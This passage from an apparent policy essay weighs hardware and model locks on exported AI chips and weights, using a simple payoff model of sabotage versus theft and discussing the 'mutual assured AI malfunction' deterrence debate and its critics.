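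Buyers' recent behaviour suggests that many will accept a lot of remote control if the product is good enough. Until November 2026 Chinese companies rented large numbers of NVIDIA chips abroad, even though a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Some buyers pay more to own their servers. In early November they were paying about $1.2 million more for a smuggled B300 server than three years' rental would have cost, though fear of being cut off is only one possible reason.

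Locks can only drive away buyers who have another supplier. China has its own chipmakers and a long-standing policy of relying less on American technology, so it would probably be switching with or without locks. A small country has neither, and Huawei is unlikely to have many advanced chips to export while China can't meet its own demand. Such a country may object to an American lock but buy the chip anyway. The risk to American sales should grow as China makes more advanced chips.

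Models are different because a free alternative is already available. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. It says the appeal is ownership, since nobody can withdraw a model that users already have. A government nervous about a locked American model could immediately download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead, if it accepted being about three months behind.

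American companies therefore seem more likely to lose customers who fear being controlled if they lock their models than if they lock their chips, at least for now. The evidence for this is how people have treated rented machines and rumoured kill switches, since no buyer has yet had to choose between a chip with a compulsory lock and a similar one without.

### Sabotage in place of theft

An attacker who can't make use of a rival's model or chips may prefer to destroy them. If sabotage is worth $D$ to the attacker and costs $K$, including the expected retaliation, then in the notation of the previous section theft is the better choice while

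$$pV - C > D - K$$

With $V$ at 100 and $C$ at 20 as before, let $D$ be 50 and $K$ 30. The attacker then prefers theft to sabotage if the chance of opening the stolen asset is above 40%. A lock that reduces the chance to 30% leaves theft worth 10 and sabotage worth 20, so the attacker switches to sabotage. If the threat of retaliation raised $K$ to 50, sabotage would be worth nothing and the attacker would still choose theft. An owner who installs a good lock may therefore need deterrence by punishment more than before.

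The best-known work on sabotage between AI powers is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in this position.

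Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a state that sabotages a rival because it fears the rival's lead. Failed theft plays no part in their account. But a state that can steal the rival's model can keep up, and a working lock removes that option, so the state must fall behind, negotiate or attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want strong protection for weights and chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

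Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a reply for RAND, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and warned that such attacks could escalate. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

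Locks could make Arnold's problem worse or better. Confidential computing hides what a data centre is doing from foreign spies and even from its own operator, so a rival government that can see only the building's size and electricity use may assume the worst. The hardware that IFP proposes could instead let a country prove to a rival that no training run had exceeded an agreed size, without revealing the model, but this would help only if the rival trusted the hardware.

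A rival that benefits from a model also has less reason to sabotage it. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Alibaba needs Claude to stay running so it can keep collecting its answers. If a developer stopped theft, distillation and lawful sales to a rival country, that country would no longer have an interest in the model's survival.

The locks can help a saboteur, who could stop many machines without explosives by setting off tamper responses, stealing a kill-switch key or attacking the computers that issue licences.

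Exports add easier targets, since a data centre in a partner country may be nearer to the attacker and less well defended than one in the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government that accepts an American AI package might reasonably ask where the data centre will be built, because an attack on it by a rival of the United States would do its damage on the host's territory.
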